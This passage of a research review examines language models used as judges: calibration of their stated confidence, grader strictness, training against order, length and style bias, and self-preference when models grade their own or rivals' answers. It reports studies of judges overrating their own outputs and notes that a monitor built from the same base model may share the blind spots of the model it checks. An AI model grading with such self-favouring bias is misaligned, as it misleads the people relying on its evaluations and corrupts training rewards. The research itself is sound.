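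### Stated confidence in newer models

Norman and colleagues did not measure calibration because they lacked token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that access to these probabilities has since narrowed: Anthropic has never offered them for Claude, Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI now provides them only in some configurations. Hsiao therefore asked the judge models to state their confidence in words and numbers.

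The task was to decide whether a text was faithful to its source, using 2,700 examples from nine datasets. Hsiao compared a plain prompt with one that warned the judge about its past overconfidence and told it to argue both sides before deciding. Accuracy gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful texts.

| Judge | Accuracy, plain prompt | Calibration error, plain prompt | Calibration error, with warning and debate |
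|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.7% | 11.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3% | 12.7% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.3% | 8.4% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% | 10.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.7% | 17.7% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 13.1% | 11.2% |

GPT-5.4 was no more accurate than GPT-4o, released almost two years earlier, and its calibration was worse under both prompts. Claude Sonnet's calibration also worsened between versions 4 and 4.6, while Gemini's improved. When Hsiao tested the two additions separately, the warning produced nearly all of the gain in calibration. This one-sentence warning helped every model, so their usual confidence was evidently too high. Even with the warning, GPT-5.4 was still off by nine points on average.

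GPT-6 Astra did better in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, which used other tasks. When it stated at least 90% confidence, it was wrong on 3.5% of RewardBench pairs and 2.0% of JudgeBench pairs, roughly in line with that confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence was a poorer guide to its mistakes. It had stated at least 90% confidence in 68% of the JudgeBench verdicts it got wrong, compared with 25% for GPT-6. It was also that confident in about half of the verdicts it reversed when the answers swapped places, while GPT-6 never was.

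Good calibration on these benchmarks doesn't carry over to every kind of judging. Li, Miao and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4 whether 200 general answers contained made-up claims, without giving it a source to check them against. It agreed with the human labels 56% of the time, little better than chance, but its stated confidence averaged 96%. The researchers did not run GPT-6 on this task.

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested 13 judges, mostly small open models, on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, summaries and code. Corrections to the judges' probabilities that were fitted on one task often failed on another. Fitting a new temperature on 16 labelled examples from the new task made the probabilities worse in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for a standard correction carried over from another task. A company could therefore calibrate its flagship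 on average and still leave each customer to check its calibration on their own tasks.

Newer models are not reliably better calibrated on general knowledge questions either. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. This is weaker evidence about judging, because the models were rating their own quiz answers, but it is consistent with Hsiao's results.

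### Separating a strict grader from a weak model

Judges with similar accuracy can give a model different marks, because one may err by passing bad answers and another by failing good ones. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) asked ten recent models to grade another model's answers to difficult questions, with the correct answers provided. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, though this figure is somewhat inflated because the judges' own near-unanimous verdict served as the correct label for most items. The share of errors that came from accepting a wrong answer differed by up to 56 percentage points between judges.

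*Legal Research Bench* (2026) chose GPT-5.4 over Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade legal research, although Gemini had a slightly higher kappa with the experts, at 0.726 against 0.715. Gemini wrongly failed about three answers for each one it wrongly passed, while GPT-5.4's errors were nearly balanced. This difference mattered because an answer must satisfy every item on a list to pass, so each item gives a strict grader another chance to fail a good answer.

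The UK AI Security Institute has a statistical method for measuring such differences. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, treat each grade as the result of several influences:

underlying score = baseline + grader's leniency + model's quality + adjustment for that grader with that model

The method also estimates cut-offs that turn the underlying score into a grade from 1 to 10, so moving from 9 to 10 can take a bigger improvement than moving from 5 to 6.

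Suppose a person and a judge grade the same answers from two models, with these average grades:

| Grader | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 8 | 7 |
| Judge | 7 | 5 |

If model B had been graded only by the judge, nobody could tell whether its 5 came from weak answers or a strict grader. All four averages together help distinguish these causes. Both graders put A ahead, which is evidence that its answers are better. The judge grades both models lower than the person does, which is evidence that the judge is stricter. But the gap is one point for A and two for B, and the last term of the equation captures that difference. The judge may favour A, perhaps because it is related to A, or it may have detected a fault in B that the person missed.

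The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each influence instead of one number. With few grades the range is wide, so the analyst can see that an apparent bias might be chance. Dubois and colleagues also add terms for question difficulty and answer length, and they group graders into people and machines to see whether the groups differ.

The same model can separate noise from consistent disagreement. In one example, graders' agreement was worse than chance, but it rose substantially after the researchers removed each grader's estimated leniency. The graders had mostly ranked the answers alike but used different parts of the scale. A company could correct that by adjusting the scores, whereas random disagreement would need a better judge or repeated grading.

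All the examples in the paper use simulated data, so they show how the method works but don't measure how biased real judges are. The method also needs several graders to score overlapping sets of answers, and it depends on a trustworthy human reference. If both people and judges give extra credit for confident prose, the method will count that credit as quality. Norman and colleagues say a next step for their own data is a related analysis that would divide the variation in verdicts among items, repeated runs and answer orders.

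### Does judging improve by itself?

These results could mean that companies needn't train flagship models to judge, because judging improves along with everything else. This is plausible because, for example, a judge largely has to solve a logic puzzle to decide which of two solutions is right, so a model that gets better at puzzles gets better at judging solutions to them.

The evidence of improvement is strong on questions with definite right answers. On JudgeBench, OpenAI's models rose from a kappa of 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.487 for GPT-4.1 and 0.606 for GPT-5.4. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, GPT-5.4 was allowed a little reasoning and picked the right answer 90.9% of the time, compared with 81.2% in the June audit, where reasoning was off. The prompts also differed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower in the newer study, so reasoning may not explain the whole gain. GPT-6 Astra reached 93.1%.

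The comparison between GPT-6 and JEV also suggests that general ability helps a judge much less when everything it needs is in the material it is given. GPT-6 led by 28 points on logic puzzles and 14 on mathematics, where a judge has to work something out. The two were within about two points of each other when judging the quality of chat answers and whether a model should have refused a request.

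Sensitivity to answer order has also fallen, although no one has publicly described training against it. GPT-6 changed its verdict on only 0.9% of JudgeBench pairs when the answers swapped places. But in the June audit, GPT-5.4 had more position bias than the older GPT-4o, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. General improvement may reduce this bias in the long run, but a new release may still have more of it than the one before.

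The results on agreement with people give little support to the argument that more capable models are better judges. OpenAI's three models had nearly the same kappa on MT-Bench, at 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457. Noise in the human labels may be hiding a better judge's advantage there. Labels on another benchmark, a factual one, were often wrong when a human adjudicator checked answers that both GPT-6 and JEV had apparently misjudged, and the evidence didn't support 24 of the 26 labels. But noise can't explain why newer models hadn't improved on software, because a held-out person did better than they did on the same ratings.

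Calibration also did not reliably improve from one generation to the next in Hsiao's tests, which fits the theory of training rewards. GPT-6's better figures may mean that calibration has begun to improve in the newest models, that OpenAI trained for it, or just that the tasks suited GPT-6.

Companies may not need to train their flagships as judges, because a better prompt fixed part of the calibration problem and a correction outside the model can fix more. It is also unclear how much training would help. Vaugrante and Hagendorff included DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 among the models they tested, and no model was consistently the best, even though these two come from the two companies that have disclosed using their own models as judges in training. Their tasks were fairly easy, however, and a harder test might have shown a difference.

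Adding more judges is a poor substitute for a better one, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which a decision model was confidently wrong. In 73 of them, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. Some of these 73 cases may be errors in the labels. The rest are mistakes that several companies' models share, and neither a vote nor a consistency check would reveal them.

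## Experiments in training judges to ignore order, length and style

OpenAI has not said whether training caused GPT-6 Astra's low sensitivity to answer order, but several research groups have described how they trained smaller judges to ignore irrelevant features. Most worked on answer order, which is the easiest to train against because swapping two answers never changes which one is better.

### Swapping the answers in the training data

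The simplest method is swap augmentation, which adds a copy of each training pair with the answers in the opposite order and the label flipped. If the better answer comes first in 60% of the original pairs, a judge can be right 60% of the time by always choosing the first answer. With the copies added, a judge that does this is right only half the time.

Shuffling the order has much the same effect and needs no extra data. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes Rubric-ARM, a judge that saw answers in random order during training. Its results stayed stable when the researchers reversed or shuffled the test answers. RRM-7B, an earlier judge with 7 billion parameters, scored 75.8% on a test of instruction following with the answers in one order and 29.6% in another. The average is about 53%, little better than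 guessing. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, gave the same judge answers in random order and measured 53.6%. Rubric-ARM differs from RRM-7B in other ways, such as its use of rubrics, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its stability came from the shuffling.

Swap augmentation stops a judge from gaining by favoring one position, but it doesn't penalize the habit. When a judge can't tell which answer is better, always choosing the first is right half the time, the same as any other way of guessing. So training doesn't push the judge to drop the habit in close cases, where it matters most. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when the two answers are similar in quality.

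### Rewarding the right verdict in both orders

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) closed this gap with a second reward. They used GRPO and 22,000 pairs of answers to train Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 32 billion. About three-quarters of the pairs came from chat requests, and a model wrote the worse answer in each by responding to a distorted version of the request. The other pairs each contained one right and one wrong solution to a mathematics problem.

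Each training batch contains both orders of a pair. The judge earns an accuracy reward of 1 for each correct verdict, and a consistency reward of 1 only if it is correct in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer is correct in only one of the two orders, so it earns half the possible accuracy reward and no consistency reward.

The consistency reward also makes a difference when the judge has no idea which answer is better. These are its average rewards for three ways of guessing:

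| Way of guessing | Accuracy reward | Consistency reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the first answer | 0.50 | 0 |
| Toss a coin each time | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Settle on one answer and choose it in both orders | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The accuracy reward is the same in all three rows, but the consistency reward is highest for a guess that doesn't depend on order. This hurts calibration, because the judge learns to repeat an arbitrary choice when the honest response would be that it can't tell.

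A judge that states probabilities could avoid this. The Brier reward already penalises probabilities that vary for the same pair, so applying it to both orders would train a judge to be calibrated and to ignore position. A judge that couldn't tell the answers apart would do best by stating 50%. J1 doesn't test this, because it returns verdicts or scores rather than probabilities.

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained judges that score one answer at a time, so order can't affect the scores. Training still used pairs of answers, and the judge was rewarded when it scored the better one higher. The table compares the two formats, in percent, on answer pairs with a known correct choice.

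| Judge | Pairs: right in both orders | Pairs: verdict changed | Single answers: right | Single answers: tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion | 61.2 | 21.9 | 65.0 | 13.7 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 65.2 | 14.5 | 69.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, trained in both formats | 67.0 | 17.0 | 70.6 | 10.5 |

Even after training against position bias, the judges changed 15% to 22% of their verdicts when the answers swapped places. The comparison gives no rates for the same models before training, so it doesn't show how much the training reduced the bias.

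JudgeBench offers a rough before-and-after test, because Whitehouse and colleagues counted a verdict as correct only if it was right in both orders. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 48.6% to 60.0%, while Qwen rose only from 70.8% to 71.4%. Greater accuracy alone would raise these scores. EvalPlanner, a judge of the same size that an earlier team trained on the same data without J1's rewards, reached 56.6%, so most of the Llama model's gain may not have come from the consistency reward. The gap was wider at 8 billion parameters, where J1 scored 42.0% and EvalPlanner 30.2%.

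Scoring each answer separately avoids order effects, but it can lower accuracy. If ties were broken at random, J1's single-answer judges would be right about 72% to 76% of the time, roughly the same as its pairwise judges tested in one order. On the same test, however, an 8-billion-parameter judge from Xu and colleagues was right 75.7% of the time with pairs and 70.3% with single answers, counting ties as half right. A judge that sees both answers can check the points where they differ.

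The order of the options in a rubric can also affect a judge's choices. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared a fixed order with a balanced one and found that GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge it tested, chose a different best answer for 21% to 38% of prompts. The bias was small on average but large enough on individual answers to change the winner.

### Training against several biases at once

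Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, made the broadest attempt. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on examples derived from JudgeLM, the collection that Li and colleagues used for their calibration experiment. They altered the order, length and formatting of answers while keeping the meaning the same, and then trained the judge in three stages:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the judge imitates assessments that give a rubric, some reasoning and a verdict.
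2. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes one output more likely relative to another. Here the preferred assessment ignores the irrelevant change and the rejected one is swayed by it.
3. GRPO is meant to make the scores a judge gives to single answers agree with its choices between pairs. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave one rewritten sentence an 8 and another a 6, then called them a tie when it saw both.

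Two details of the second and third stages weaken the case that they remove bias. The preferred assessments come from a stronger judge, so if that judge favours long answers, the new one can learn to favour them too. In the third stage, the reward measures accuracy by comparing each output with reference scores. It never compares the judge's verdicts with one another, so consistency would improve only as the judge got closer to the reference.

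Yang and colleagues removed each stage in turn from the 8-billion-parameter judge and measured its agreement with the labels on three tests, in percent:

| Version | PandaLM | JudgeLM | FairJudge's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.6 | 73.8 | 66.4 |
| Without supervised fine-tuning | 74.1 | 76.3 | 68.6 |
| Without DPO | 75.7 | 77.6 | 68.2 |
| Without GRPO | 74.5 | 76.8 | 68.9 |
| All three stages | 76.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 |

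The DPO stage, which targets bias, raised agreement with labels by 1.1 points on PandaLM, the test with human labels, and by 3.4 points on FairJudge's own test, which was made by the same process as the training data. But agreement with labels doesn't measure bias, and the published results don't include how many verdicts changed when the answers were swapped or one was padded. They therefore can't show that the judge became less sensitive to order or length.

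Agreement between the trained judge's scores for single answers and its verdicts on pairs rose from 60.6% to 65.5%, compared with 52.9% for DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model. The two still disagreed about a third of the time.

### Judges trained for other purposes

Some length bias may come from judges choosing the wrong criterion. In one example from Hong and colleagues, the user wanted a project description of one or two sentences, but the judge chose to assess completeness, which tends to favour longer answers.

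Their training method, self-distillation, uses the short reasons that human raters gave for their choices. The judge first writes an assessment without seeing the reason. The same model then reads the reason and calculates how likely it would have been to write each word of that assessment, and training moves the judge towards those probabilities. In the example, the reason shifted the model from completeness towards precision, focus and adherence to the request. Hong and colleagues got the best results when they left out the 70% of words where the reason most increased the model's certainty. They think those words teach the judge particular phrases rather than the idea behind them.

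A 30-billion-parameter judge trained this way scored 80.5% on the chat questions in RM-Bench, which presents answers in several styles. The same model trained only on whether its verdicts were correct scored 74.1%. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78.0% and 68.9%. These results suggest some resistance to style, although the scores also include pairs in which style doesn't favour the wrong answer. The experiment gives no evidence on order, because both kinds of judge saw the answers swapped on successive passes through the data, and Hong and colleagues didn't measure position bias.

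*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a single 14-billion-parameter model to write out a discussion among several imagined judges before reaching a verdict, and did the same with a 32-billion-parameter model in a further test. The training data were about 8,500 real discussions among models, all of which had ended in the correct verdict. None of the four rewards used in training concerned answer order, yet the 14-billion model kept its verdict on 82.6% of JudgeBench pairs when the two answers swapped places, compared with 79.4% for the best of five other judges, some with 70 billion parameters. On RewardBench it was slightly less consistent than a 7-billion-parameter judge.

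Qian and colleagues credit the discussion format, but their consistency results don't include the model before training, so it may already have been fairly consistent. One result also looks wrong. On RM-Bench, they report that the judge was right in both orders 89.5% of the time but right overall only 87.5%, which is impossible if both figures describe the same verdicts.

Judges that run code can check some requirements directly, regardless of an answer's style. Xu and colleagues trained judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters to write and run short Python programs. In one test, a user wanted a letter entirely in capitals with the letter O at least 40 times. The trained judge counted the letters, found that the second answer contained lower-case text and chose the first. The original Qwen model miscounted both and preferred the second answer, partly because it had more detail. On pairs that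 tested this kind of instruction, the 8-billion-parameter judge was right 80.8% of the time, compared with 58.4% before training. But code can't determine which of two condolence letters is kinder, and a version trained without code did slightly better on chat and safety. The researchers tested each pair in only one random order, so they didn't measure position bias directly.

### Asking in both orders

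A user can cancel position bias without training the judge by asking it twice, with the answers swapped the second time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends accepting the verdict if it is the same both times and recording a tie otherwise. It calls this "swap augmentation" as well, although no training takes place.

The drawback of this rule is that it can produce many ties. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three ordinary models on 1,120 pairs and found that swapping the order led to inconsistent verdicts in 25% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 76% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Under the tie rule, the Llama model would therefore score about three-quarters of the pairs as ties.

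Averaging the probabilities from the two orders keeps more information, but the result is less exact near the ends of the scale. Suppose a judge's unbiased estimate is 90%, and its bias multiplies or divides the odds by 2.7 depending on the order. Its two probabilities will be about 96% and 77%, which average to 86%. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 90%.

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls, but a statistical correction can avoid most of the extra calls. *DIAL* (2026) estimates how strongly each judge leans towards one position and corrects for it when combining verdicts. Its estimates held up when only 5% of pairs were judged in both orders, and also when the researchers added artificial judges that chose the first answer 90% of the time. Each model needs its own correction, since *BayesJudge* (2026) found a strong preference for the second answer in Claude Haiku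 4.5 and almost none in DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Training a judge only to ignore order is hard to justify. Averaging over both orders works on closed models and removes the effect of order from the final result, whereas J1's judges still changed at least one verdict in seven after training when the order was reversed. Averaging can't do the same for length and style, because they have no opposite order to average over. Rewriting both answers in the same style before judging them might change their quality. The case for bias-aware training therefore rests mainly on length and style, for which the published evidence is weakest.

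### Consistent errors, useful length and hidden biases

A judge can give the same wrong verdict in both orders. J1's largest judge was right in both orders on 61% of pairs and changed its verdict on 22%, so it was consistently wrong on about 17%. The smaller Qwen judge changed its verdict less often but was consistently wrong at least as often. JudgePanel did worse at predicting people's preferences in chat. It kept its verdict on 75% of pairs but was right in both orders on only 35%, so on about 40% it repeated a verdict that didn't match the human label. Some of those labels record one person's taste and would be hard for any judge to predict. J1's consistency reward guards against stable errors on the training data because it requires both verdicts to be correct, while a reward for agreement alone would not.

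Length is harder to handle because the extra content in a longer answer sometimes makes it better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests telling the judge to penalise unnecessary length, or cutting every answer to a fixed length first. Cutting an answer can remove its conclusion. A fixed penalty can also reverse a correct verdict. If a thorough 600-word answer deserves 8 and a thin 200-word answer deserves 7, subtracting half a point per 100 words leaves them with 5 and 6.

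Comparing an answer with a padded copy of itself, an approach similar to FairJudge's, is safer because the extra words add nothing. But someone still has to decide what counts as padding. A beginner may need a worked example that an expert finds useless, so a judge trained on experts' idea of padding could learn to mark down answers that beginners need.

Training against known biases may also leave others in place. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* warns that other biases remain after position bias is gone. One example is emotional tone, which swayed recent models in Lukassen and colleagues' tests. J1's results show no sign that training against one bias made another worse. Its 70-billion-parameter judge's score on RM-Bench rose from 69.5% to 82.7%, although none of J1's rewards concerned style. But EvalPlanner reached 82.1% without those rewards, so better judging in general probably explains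 most of the gain.

### Larger models and newer answers

No known published experiment has used any of these methods on a flagship-scale model. The largest judge in these experiments, J1's Llama model, has 70 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3, a flagship model from 2024, has 671 billion. FairJudge's largest model has 8 billion, and Yang and colleagues leave larger models to future work. A flagship might need less of this training, because stronger models often start with less bias, but it would have to resist bias across many more kinds of task.

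The answers a judge evaluates will change too. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, used three training methods to train three models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on mathematics answers from older, weaker models. In all nine combinations of model and method, the judges scored 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on answers from newer, stronger models, on a measure that allows for order effects. Part of the drop may be because the newer answers are harder to compare, but retraining on them raised every judge's score on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

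A company could avoid some of this problem by training its flagship to judge during the model's own reinforcement learning. The judge would then keep learning as the answers it graded changed, as Moonshot intended for K2's critic. But customers also use flagships to grade answers from other companies' models, including models released after the flagship's training ended.

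## Models grading their own answers and those of rivals

A flagship model may favor its own answers when a customer asks it to rank them against competitors' answers. A similar problem can arise in training when a model grades its own answers, as Kimi K2 did. A judge can be accurate about other models' answers and still overrate its own, so this bias needs a separate test.

### Deserved and undeserved high marks

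A model that ranks its own answer first may have written the best one. Self-preference is how much higher the model rates its own answer than the quality warrants. Measuring it requires a standard of quality independent of the judge, such as an answer key, human ratings or other models' verdicts.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used other models. Eight recent models answered 620 questions that American doctors had asked in the course of their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who wrote them. The researchers calculated

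self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive result means the model placed its own answer nearer the top than the other models did. The ranks in this table follow from the published win rates.

| Judge | Rank it gave its own answers | Rank the other judges gave them | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
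| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

All eight models overrated their own answers by this measure. Counting how often each model ranked its own answers above the others would not have shown this. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also ranked them best. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own above only 18.8%, but still placed them slightly higher than the other judges did.

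However, a model can't rank its own answers higher than first. The other judges placed Opus's answers second on average, so Opus could not have overrated them by much more than one place. Its score of 0.97 is close to that maximum and doesn't show that Opus is a third as biased as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Comparing scores instead of ranks can mislead in another way. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of the competition. Its scores for its own answers were low evidently because it graded all the answers strictly.

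*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge's bias towards its own model family can be missed unless its scores are compared with other judges' scores for the same answers. Judges from four families of open models compared answers from those families, but never answers they had written themselves. The Qwen and Yi judges each scored their own family's answers 7.6 points higher than judges from the other families did. Qwen's answers received 62% of the available points from the Qwen judge and 54% from the others, while Yi's received 50% from the Yi judge and 42% from the others. If each judge's score for its own family were considered alone, only Qwen would seem to favour its family.

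Other models are an imperfect standard, because they can all be wrong. Ansari and colleagues reported their results before doctors had finished reviewing the medical answers, so the study shows that each model rates its own answers higher than other models rate them, but not which ratings are right.

### Whether stronger models are fairer

The early experiments on whether models favour their own answers lacked a good control. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reported that models better at recognising their own news summaries also favoured them more. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated that experiment and three others with a stricter comparison.

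They looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, so that a vote for it was undeserved. They then replaced it with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question. A judge that can't solve a problem may choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it, so only the difference counts:

undeserved self-preference = chance of choosing its own bad answer − chance of choosing another model's bad answer

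Across 37,448 comparisons, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference disappeared. For the news summaries, the preference reversed. When GPT-4's own summary was the worse one, it chose that summary a little under half the time, but it chose other models' worse summaries about 20 percentage points more often.

The remainder tended to grow with model size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it rose from 3 points in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to 19 points in one with 72 billion. The exact figure for the larger model is uncertain because the researchers could use only 50 of its mistakes, presumably on the hardest questions.

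*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 20 models favor their own answers over equally good ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every model's answers to 100 everyday requests from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within a quarter of a point. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones twice, with the order swapped. The researchers calculated how often it chose its own answer both times, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer both times when neither was its own.

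Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, a bias of 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite bias, choosing its own answer in 19% of pairs, against a baseline of 42%.

To measure judging ability, Yang and colleagues gave each model 100 pairs of answers in which one was better by at least 2.5 points. Thirteen models chose correctly at least 80% of the time. Of these, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8, and three fell in between. Two versions of DeepSeek's flagship, DeepSeek-V3 from March 2025 and the later V3.2, both chose the better answer 82% of the time, but the bias was 2 points in the older model and 23 in the newer one.

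There are reasons to be cautious about any single figure in this study. If GPT-5 and Gemini missed a real difference between two answers, a judge that detected it would look biased, which could explain part of Claude's result. The baseline corrects for judges whose choices change with the order of the answers, but not for a judge's preference for a style that it also happens to write in. Two strong reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, did no better than chance on the easy pairs. That is hard to believe, and may be related to the prompt's requirement of a single-letter answer.

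Self-preference also depends on the kind of task. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found self-preference in five of six judges and almost none in Claude Haiku 4.5. It notes that in an earlier study, the same Claude model strongly favored its own programming answers but disfavored its own medical ones. A judge could therefore pass a test on one subject and still be unfair on another.

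In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) reports a less worrying result. Judges trained to have different characters evaluated the same stories, and they favoured those from their own character or model family only slightly. Judging stories is a narrow task, but the result is in line with the 3-to-8-point lifts that Awuni and colleagues measured for model families. A judge's character also shifted its scores on identical stories, so a company that gives its next flagship a new character may change the scores that flagship gives every model, even without favouritism.

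Models therefore seem to favour answers from their own family, though usually only modestly. An individual model's preference for its own answers can be large, even in one as recent as GPT-5.6 Sol. Progress in general ability hasn't removed this preference, so a company that wants an impartial flagship would have to train for impartiality. No known company document describes such training.

### Recognition, familiar wording and shared training data

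One proposed cause of self-preference is that a model recognises its own text and scores it higher. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models still favour their own work when they haven't written the text. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, and repeated this 30 times. The choices were distinctive enough for a simple program to identify the model 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The models then scored the selections without knowing which model had made each one. They showed no self-preference after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same score.

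A second explanation is that judges give higher ratings to wording they can easily predict. Such text has low perplexity, meaning the model would have given each successive word a high probability. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that model. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges rated predictable answers more highly whether or not they had written them.

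Awuni and colleagues found the same pattern across model families. On average, a judge gave each token of its own family's answers about twice the probability it gave tokens in other families' answers. Controlling for predictability reduced judges' preference for their own family by 61%. This is a correlation, and some of the preference remained, but predictability would explain why a judge can favour a model from its own family whose answers it has never seen.

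Chae and colleagues think their result counts against this explanation, because a model's own selection of story ingredients should be the most familiar to it. But every sentence on the list was written in advance, so the selections didn't show any model's phrasing. If phrasing causes the bias, its disappearance is at least as easy to explain.

Training data can spread that phrasing from one company's models to another's. Many developers train their models on text written by a stronger model. If that stronger model or a related one later serves as the judge, it may reward habits that the newly trained model copied from it, a problem called preference leakage. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) lists three connections that can cause preference leakage: the judge wrote the training data, the judge and the model that wrote the data belong to the same family, or one of them is descended from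 the other.

If a start-up trains its model on answers from Claude, a Claude judge might overrate that model, even though the start-up competes with Anthropic. Outsiders can rarely detect this, because most companies don't disclose where their training data came from. The same concern applies to judges trained on simulated votes, such as those that learned from Gemini's seven personas.

### Blind spots when one network writes and judges

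A judge can also overrate its own answers even if it has no preference for its own work. A reader's comment on the forum page for *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* suggests that a judge grades an answer by, in effect, answering the question itself and checking whether the two answers agree. They are more likely to agree if the same model wrote both, including when both are wrong.

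Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. To grade its answers, it works through each question again and repeats 15 of its 20 mistakes, so it approves 15 wrong answers. A different model that would have made only four of those 20 mistakes approves four. The first model isn't favouring itself, because it would approve another model's answer with the same mistake just as readily. But if its verdicts serve as rewards in training, they will reinforce 15 errors instead of four.

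Roytburg and colleagues checked whether such shared mistakes could explain the self-preference they still found. They repeated the comparison using only other models' answers that contained the same mistake as the judge's own. The results were similar, though less precise, so shared mistakes are probably not the whole explanation.

A model judging its own work might notice signs of trouble that an outsider would miss. Garg cites research in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data could. But Garg worries that a monitor built from the same base model may also share the values and blind spots of the model it checks.

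Tasks with checkable answers avoid the circularity of a model grading itself, because a program can check the answers independently of the model's judgment. Moonshot relied on such tasks for K2's critic.

But answer keys are most plentiful where favouritism is the smallest problem. In Roytburg and colleagues' tests, the stricter comparison removed about 99% of the apparent self-preference in mathematics, compared with 83% in translation, 79% in following everyday instructions and 68% in truthfulness. The remaining self-preference was largest on tasks that a program can't easily check.

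MMLU is a useful exception, since it has an answer key and the larger models still favoured their own mistakes on it. A company could use such questions to train against the bias if it included wrong answers from other models. A critic trained to grade only its own solutions, as K2's seems to have been, can learn which of them are wrong but isn't trained to treat its own and other models' mistakes alike.

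### A company's judge and its competitors

A company whose flagship ranks rival models has a conflict of interest even if nobody there wants to cheat. The company chooses the judge, writes the grading instructions and decides which results to publish. It also trains the flagship to write in the way it thinks best, and the flagship is likely to judge other models' answers by the same standard, which would put rivals trained to write differently at a disadvantage.

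Leaderboard margins are small enough for self-preference to matter. Awuni and colleagues found that judges favoured their own family of models by an average of 6.7 points. In the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking, eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were smaller than that, and the median gap was 1.09 points. The comparison only gives a sense of scale, because the 6.7 points were measured on different models. Ansari and colleagues cite a review which found that OpenAI's models are the most commonly used judges in medicine, and in their own test these models also showed the most self-preference.

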